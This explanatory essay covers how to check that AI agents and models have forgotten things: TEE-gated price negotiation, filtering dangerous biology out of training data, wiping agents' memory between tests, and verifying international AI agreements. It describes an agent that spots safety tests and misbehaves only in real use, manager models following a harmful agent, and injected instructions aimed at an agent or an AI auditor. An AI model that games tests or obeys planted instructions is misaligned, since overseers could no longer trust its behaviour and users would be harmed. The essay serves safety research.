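Bottazzi and Park left out the real TEE partly to save money, but using one would also have hidden the replies they wanted to score. They treat disclosure as a sign of trust, although a model may withhold information simply to bargain better. Each run consisted of one reply, not a whole negotiation, and newer models may behave differently.

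### The Diplomacy trial

Bottazzi and Park designed this experiment after an earlier trial had an unexpected result. In that trial, language models played Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances and plan their moves in secret. The players negotiated in the ordinary way in one version, while in the other their plans stayed protected unless they reached a pact. With protection, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly, although the researchers had expected alliances to be more numerous and stronger.

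They suspect that the models did not recognise that they were protected. But a player unaware of the protection should play as usual, not less cooperatively, and in the later experiment a mere claim of protection made models more open on average. The paper gives no figures for the trial, so its result supports little more than caution about protected negotiation.

### Labels and good records

Some newer models also give too little weight to evidence. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, as managers of several other agents, one with a harmful goal. When another agent contradicted the harmful agent's advice, the manager still followed the harmful agent in 72% of cases on average. An agent's displayed identity strongly influenced whether the manager trusted it, even though anyone can fake such a label.

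A confident tone can also mislead AI judges. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI judges had to tell whether an agent had really finished a task it claimed to have finished. The judges put too much weight on confident language, and none got an AUC above 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. "I have permanently deleted the price" is also a confident claim to have finished a task.

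Agents also check less as they come to trust a partner. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had models play a survival game in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin and relying on a wrong answer could be fatal. Four of six models checked an always-reliable teammate about 60% to 85% less than they did when they had no memory of earlier games. This was sensible in that game, where the model that never learned to trust did worst. Forgetting is different because a broken promise may never be discovered. A buyer that remembered every price it had promised to forget could still have a clean record, and the seller's agent would check it less and less.

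### Letting ordinary code hold the price

The seller's company can fix this by having an ordinary program, rather than the model, decide whether to disclose the price. The program stores the price, checks the attestation, and releases the price only if every check passes. The model that handles the correspondence never has the price in its context, so nobody can persuade it to reveal the price.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a check of this kind for API routers, which forward an agent's requests to various AI companies and can read everything that passes through. They put the part of the router that handles the text inside a TEE. Before sending anything, a small program on the customer's machine runs the usual checks on the attestation's signature, fingerprint and random number. It also checks that the TEE is not in debugging mode, which would expose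 its contents, and that the attestation covers the certificate of the current connection.

The program sends nothing unless every check passes. It then accepts only that certificate for the rest of the session, so the operator can't quietly switch to another server. Opening a session took 12 milliseconds, and each small request took about 6 milliseconds longer. These delays are too short to justify checking a reliable partner less often.

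Xie and colleagues contrast this with systems that let the customer verify a signature only after the reply arrives, when the customer has already sent the secret. Other designs make a similar division. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, in which agents check one another's attested software before working together. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) describes a system that certifies evidence in code and keeps every language model outside the part that must be trustworthy.

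This arrangement works well against false acceptances, provided the code makes the right checks, which WhatsApp's app at first did not. It helps less with false rejections. The program can send a fixed figure such as $41,000 by itself, but an inventor's agent still has to choose what to explain, and it may withhold details even after the code has confirmed that the TEE is genuine. Bottazzi and Park's instructions asked the agent to weigh the risk of a leak, but the inventor could instead tell it to disclose everything.

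The model outside still decides how to act on the result. If the check fails, it can ask for another server, negotiate without revealing the minimum, or look for another buyer.

### Checking what another agent says it did

Code can also sort the claims that agents send one another. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol in which each claim comes with entries from a log that the sending agent can't write to. The receiver's software checks those entries in about a millisecond and marks the claim as proven, failed or unproven. It never accepts the sender's word alone as proof, so a bare "I have forgotten your price" would count as unproven at best.

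In a test with 926 messages, 712 of them false, the software accepted 10 of the false ones. In all 10 cases, a program had passed its tests, somebody had then changed it so that it failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, has no means of checking the claims in a message, so a receiver that relied on it alone would have accepted all 712 false ones.

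Those errors matter for forgetting because a record of a deletion can go out of date in the same way. A log could show that the buyer deleted the supplier profile on Monday, even though a backup restored it on Tuesday. Ghosh states that the protocol can't prove that something is still true, nor that something is absent, since the sender chooses which entries to show. It could at most prove that a deletion took place, and only if the seller trusts whoever runs the log, so a log run by the buyer's company would be weak evidence.

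### Does the attested program really delete everything?

Code can check whether a fingerprint matches, but somebody has to understand what the program does to decide which fingerprint to accept. The program might write the price to an error log when it crashes. It might also call a database's delete function, which can hide a record without erasing it, as Chakraborttii and colleagues showed. A reviewer who understood the program but not the database would miss this.

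A basic result in computer science implies that no automatic check can get the answer right for every possible program. Xie and colleagues therefore kept the code that handles the text to 851 lines, short enough for a customer or the customer's coding agent to read. They planted ten faults in it, one at a time, and asked two coding agents to look for them. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm about the clean version. Ten faults is a small sample, though, and an agent that catches 74% of such faults would find all ten about 5% of the time. A malicious programmer would also hide a fault more carefully. Xie and colleagues don't treat the result as proof that such reviews catch every fault.

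The buyer may refuse to show its program to the seller. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) suggests putting an AI auditor inside a TEE, where it reads the private code and answers the checker's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The checker's own agent breaks a broad question into many small ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how a TEE can tie such an audit to the hash of the code. Anyone who later receives an attestation with the same hash knows that the audit covers the program now running.

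Rowstron tested the auditor on the published code of 21 computer-science papers, treating the code as private. When asked whether the code implemented its paper, the auditor answered yes for 18, partly for two and no for one. When Rowstron paired the code with a different, randomly chosen paper, the answer was no all 21 times. In an audit of Rowstron's own project, the auditor detected that the draft paper described a limit on questions but the code didn't include one. It might detect a missing deletion step in the same way.

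The auditor was less dependable on three questions about quality: whether the code was complete and tested, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Of the 63 answers to these questions, 18 changed between the two rounds, although the code was the same. Eight of the changes concerned the cryptography, the question most like the seller's. In one case the auditor called a project complete, but a coding tool with full access found that its source files were empty shells. A seller's agent should therefore ask narrow questions ("does any function write the price to disk?") and ask them more than once.

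The buyer could also plant instructions in its files, such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron sees no way to prevent this, because the auditor has to read the files. But the buyer must commit to a hash of every file before the audit starts and sign the record of what the auditor read, so a successful trick leaves signed evidence that a court could use. The trial only emulated a TEE, and it sent the code to an outside company's model, which a buyer with real secrets might not accept.

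A seller could also use an audit to get confidential information from the buyer. An audit of 40 questions with four possible answers each can reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little to extract a 256-bit encryption key, but 16 yes-or-no questions are enough to find any whole number up to 65,535. A seller could use them to learn another seller's minimum price from the buyer's files. Rowstron suggests letting the owner of the data approve each question before the auditor answers it.

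## Safety promises that depend on forgetting

A buyer that secretly remembers the seller's minimum price can cost the seller at most $9,000. Other promises to forget have far more riding on them, such as a developer's claim that its model no longer knows how to make a virus more dangerous. They also differ in who has to forget, which largely decides what kind of check can work:

| Promise | Who has to forget | Most useful check | What the check leaves open |
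|---|---|---|---|
| A model has lost dangerous knowledge | The model, in its weights | Training it further on the topic, or inspecting its training data | Better attacks, search tools, and anything the model can work out for itself |
| A model doesn't remember its tests | The tested agent | The tester restarts it from a saved state | Clues in the test, and tests that got into the training data |
| An agent is clean after reading malicious instructions or secrets | The agent and the company running it | Replaying its work from before the exposure | Copies and effects outside the agent |
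| A state kept no forbidden model or result | The state and its companies | Network records, recomputation and memory wipes | Copies on machines that inspectors don't know about |

### Dangerous knowledge

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer can write a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risk is acceptable. The developer might argue that the model doesn't know enough to help anyone carry out a cyberattack or an attack with biological weapons. The evidence needs to be especially good for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies if the knowledge turns out to still be there.

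Unlearning is weak evidence for such a case, because brief further training often restores what a model lost. The alternative is to keep the model from ever learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two terms typical of the topic, and more than 90% of documents passed. The strictest version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, which made up between 8% and 9% of the total. In another version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology.

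O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text about the forbidden topics. The filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. Further training on only harmless Wikipedia articles quickly made it stop working, but had no effect on the filtered models.

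A model trained on filtered data also provides a control that was never exposed to the hazardous knowledge, which most tests of unlearning such knowledge have lacked. An auditor who relies on filtering rather than unlearning has to check whether any dangerous documents slipped through. The auditor can search the training data for them if the developer hands over all of it.

Still, 10,000 steps isn't many. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run that can run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be harder to get than computing power, since the set they used came from a project that cost over $200,000. How hard the data is to get depends on the field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes researchers who got around a biological model's data filtering by training it further on data from 110 viruses that infect humans.

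### Later results on filtering

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant tokens instead of discarding whole documents. They had good reason to worry about short passages, because the language model GPT-2 had learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping knowledge of biology. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained on the filtered text was as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. The advantage of token filtering grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for larger ones.

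Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for about a billion weights:

| Method | Medical text needed |
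|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression during training made recovery about 20 times harder than filtering alone, while unlearning afterwards added little. But all four token counts are small. At 20 training tokens per weight, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's original training data, and 0.10 million tokens is roughly the length of a novel.

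That result doesn't necessarily contradict the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its style and vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specific facts. On medical exam questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still did worse than the document-filtered model after an attack about eight times as long, though by then it had no advantage over token filtering. A safety case that cites "tamper resistance" therefore needs to specify which attack the model resisted and how that resistance was measured.

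All these methods need someone to decide what counts as dangerous. *BioTIER* (2026) describes the hazardous part of biology as a tiny fraction of the literature, with a gradual boundary between it and useful research. The filter also has to find that fraction among hundreds of millions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that tolerates mistakes by steering the unwanted knowledge into particular weights during training and then deleting those weights. An earlier method of this kind worked even when the developer had found only half of the harmful examples.

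### Knowledge that comes back by another route

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, and the filtered models did well when given, for each question, a summary of a paper containing the answer. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summaries, so it complements filtering. But no model withstood an attacker who trained it further and also gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model much. Even so, a safety case for an agent with a search tool can't rely only on what the model doesn't know.

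The model may also be able to work out the forgotten knowledge from what it still knows. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. A model that has unlearned one way to make a chemical may find another using ordinary chemistry, and the new route could be harder to detect. Similarly, one that has unlearned a method of attacking software might rebuild it from basic programming. Removing everything the model could use to do this would make it useless to chemists and programmers. This objection also applies to filtering, and it gets stronger as models get better at reasoning.

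Barez and colleagues add that forgetting can make a model less safe. A model that knows little about security flaws may fail to notice them in code it writes. Repeated unlearning also does cumulative damage, since each round starts with a model that earlier rounds have degraded. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because the target is a specific record.

Filtering has a similar limit. It appears to work for precise facts that occur in few documents but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity weren't consistently better at resisting further training than models trained on unfiltered text.

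### Forgetting earlier tests

From about 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI agent that recognises a safety test could likewise behave safely only during the test. Barez and colleagues mention unlearning as a possible way to remove a model's knowledge of its own situation, but this would have all of unlearning's weaknesses. Another approach is to make tests so realistic that the agent can't tell them from real work.

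Realistic tests aren't enough if the agent remembers earlier ones. Tewolde and colleagues describe an agent whose aims conflict with its developer's. In real work, the agent gains 10 points by misbehaving and 1 point by behaving well. Before releasing it, the developer may test it up to twice, each time going ahead with probability 4/5. If the agent misbehaves in a test, the developer scraps it and it gets nothing.

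Suppose the tests are perfectly realistic but the agent can count its tasks. It knows there are never more than two tests, so its third task must be real. Its best plan is to behave well on the first two tasks and misbehave on the third. Both tests take place with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, so the agent does harm 64% of the time and the developer never catches it.

An agent that forgets each task has to treat them all alike. If it behaves well with probability *g*, its expected score is

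$$\left(0.2+0.16\,g+0.64\,g^2\right)\left(g+10(1-g)\right)$$

The first bracket is its chance of getting through zero, one or two tests, and the second is what it then gains from real work. The score is highest when *g* is about 0.55:

| Agent | Caught in testing | Harm in real work | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises real work | 0% | 100% | 10 |
| Can't recognise it, but counts its tasks | 0% | 64% | 6.8 |
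| Can't recognise it, and forgets each task | 52% | 22% | 2.4 |

Forgetting helps the developer in two ways, which *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) calls screening and disciplining. The developer catches many bad agents (screening), and those it doesn't catch behave better (disciplining). An agent that prefers to behave well passes every test, so there are no false alarms. More tests make the screening stronger, since an agent that misbehaves 10% of the time has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing 20 of them.

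These are theoretical results about an agent that calculates its best strategy, and they don't show how well real models recognise tests. Tewolde and colleagues also note that an agent facing several kinds of task might always behave well in one kind while hoping to misbehave in another.

The tester usually runs the agent, so they can easily make it forget. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that others can run several copies of an AI agent, erase its memory and read its code, which they can't do with a person. The tester can load the same saved state before every test, so they don't have to trust anyone's claim that the agent has forgotten.

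Two gaps remain. First, an agent that works for weeks after its release and keeps notes can tell from them that it is no longer in a test. The developer would have to write convincing fake notes for the tests or do without notes in real work, which would make the agent much less useful. Second, a model may have read about the test during training and retained that knowledge in its weights. A regulator that supplies its own test could check for this by putting random codes in the questions, as Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend for other data.

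### Cleaning an agent before it continues

Suppose an email to the buyer's agent contains a hidden instruction to copy all future quotes to a rival. The buyer's company finds the email and wants the agent to forget the instruction before it continues working. The company is both holder and checker, so it has no reason to deceive itself and can read every file. This promise should therefore be the easiest of the four to keep.

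As with a secret, deleting the email or telling the agent to ignore it can leave the instruction in the agent's notes and plans. Questioning the agent may not reveal the instruction, since it may take effect only under a condition the questions don't cover, such as a quote above $100,000. Replaying the agent's work without the email, as Yao and colleagues do for unwanted information, solves both problems inside the agent.

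But the company has to know when the exposure happened. If it finds the email on Friday and doesn't know that it arrived on Monday, it may restore Thursday's saved state, which still contains the instruction. It also has to look outside the agent. If the agent passed the instruction to a colleague's agent or put it in a shared calendar, even a clean agent could read it again. If the company wrongly believes its agent is clean, the attacker can keep using every account the agent can reach.

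Outsiders need more assurance when the agent has read their secrets. Schlegel and Sun mention an auctioneer that forgets the losing bids so that it can't use them against the same bidders next time. Bidders will want evidence that it forgets before they bid high. It's easier to show that a new agent starts with an empty memory than that an old one's memory has been erased. An attestation can cover the new agent's program and empty memory at the start of each auction, whereas erasing an old agent's memory means finding everything it wrote. The auctioneer's company could still keep the old agent running somewhere else, unless the bids could only be read inside the sealed hardware.

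### Hidden models under an international agreement

If rival states agreed to limit AI, one of them might promise to delete a forbidden model or to keep no results from an unauthorised training run. That state might cheat, and it would have the means to do it well.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes to check such promises mainly by recording network traffic:

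1. Devices on the cables record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. They send only hashes of it to the other state, so no secrets leave the building.
2. The state that owns the servers keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it.
3. The other state picks hashes at random. The owner has to put the matching traffic into an isolated room of computers in the same building.
4. At least three computers repeat the calculation that supposedly produced the traffic. Each state trusts one of them, and a third party trusts another.
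5. If all the computers agree, they release a short verdict and nothing else.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 random checks will find at least one false record 95% of the time, however many records there are. A large training run would be hard to hide because it would involve many records. But 3,000 checks would miss a single forbidden calculation among a million 99.7% of the time.

Memory wipes are optional in this design. They show what a machine holds at one moment, while the network records show what passes in and out. The wipes may seem to add nothing, because a forbidden model is useless if inspectors can explain every message that leaves its server.

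The argument for wipes is that inspection cannot account for every message. A server might leak data through radio signals or the power line, and Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to stop them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a one-megabyte description of a new training method would take just over two hours. A wipe would have to happen within those two hours to destroy the description before all of it leaked.

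Wipes would be more effective if inspectors also limited the machines' normal connections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest connecting groups of perhaps 128 chips to the outside at a speed fast enough for a chatbot's answers but too slow for the updates that machines exchange when they train a model together. If the limit were 10 megabytes per second, a complete update to a trillion-weight model, with one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours to send. If inspectors wiped the machines every six hours, the group could send only about a fifth of the update before the wipe erased the rest. Training methods that compress updates would let the group send more of each one between wipes, and frequent wipes would use up a lot of the machines' working time, since each lasts most of an hour even without disks.

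Wipes would be hard to justify if the traffic checks were nearly perfect, but at present they aren't, so wipes would be fairly valuable. However, wipes aren't ready for this use. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's, and without that ability a neighbour could help a cheating server to answer.

Checking a known server can't detect a copy stored somewhere else. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the checking of declared computers from the search for undeclared ones, which relies partly on whistleblower protections, staff interviews and espionage. They consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, whereas a model can be stored on one disk. An agreement might give good evidence that nobody is training or widely using a forbidden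 model, but very little evidence that nobody has kept one.

A state that wrongly trusts its rival could fall behind while believing that both had stopped. But a failed check doesn't prove cheating, because a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in an honest record. Cankaya warns that treating every mismatch as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, while excusing them all would invite cheating, so the two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

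### What to do when the check is weak

The surest remedy is to withhold the information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their weights private could train a model without material on dangerous biology, then give it access to a database on the subject only when it works for users they trust. The model then has nothing to forget, but the company has to decide whom to trust. It also has to choose what to leave out before training starts, and a mistake may mean training the model again. Withholding the minimum price means the seller loses some deals that would have suited both sides.

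Some information can lose its value before anyone misuses it. A company can change a password after an agent has seen it, an examiner can use each test question once, and the seller can set a new minimum every month. Schlegel and Sun also discuss *one-time programs*, which nobody can run a second time. This approach requires a steady supply of replacements, and it doesn't work for lasting facts, such as a blood donor's HIV status or the biology of a virus.

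Restarting from a known clean state suits agents better than models. If a company saves an agent's state every eight hours, a restart loses four hours of work on average, plus whatever the agent did between the exposure and its discovery. Saving more often reduces the loss, but each saved state contains another copy of any secret the agent held at the time. If a company keeps a month of saved states to protect against malicious instructions, it also keeps the secrets in them, such as other people's prices.

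The last option is to plan as if the holder remembers. A developer would release a model's weights only if the risk would be acceptable even with the dangerous knowledge restored, and would otherwise offer the model through a monitored service. With a monitored service, researchers would lose the chance to study and adapt the model, and the developer would usually keep users' conversations for a while. A state that assumed its rival had kept a forbidden model would have less reason to give up its own.

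For smaller secrets, a weak check may be all that's needed. Suppose revealing the minimum price raises the chance of a deal from 50% to 65%, and a deal is worth $5,000 to the seller. Revealing it then gains $750 on average. The talks still fail 35% of the time, and suppose a buyer that remembers the price then costs the seller $5,000 on a later sale. If *r* is the probability that the buyer remembers, revealing the price pays as long as

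$$0.35\times 5{,}000\times r < 750$$

or *r* is below about 43%. A seller that thinks a careless buyer is as likely as not to keep the price should stay silent. If the buyer then agrees to a test that finds 80% of retained prices and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, a pass would bring *r* down to about 17%, and the seller could go ahead. A 17% chance that a published model can still help someone make a pandemic virus would be far too high.
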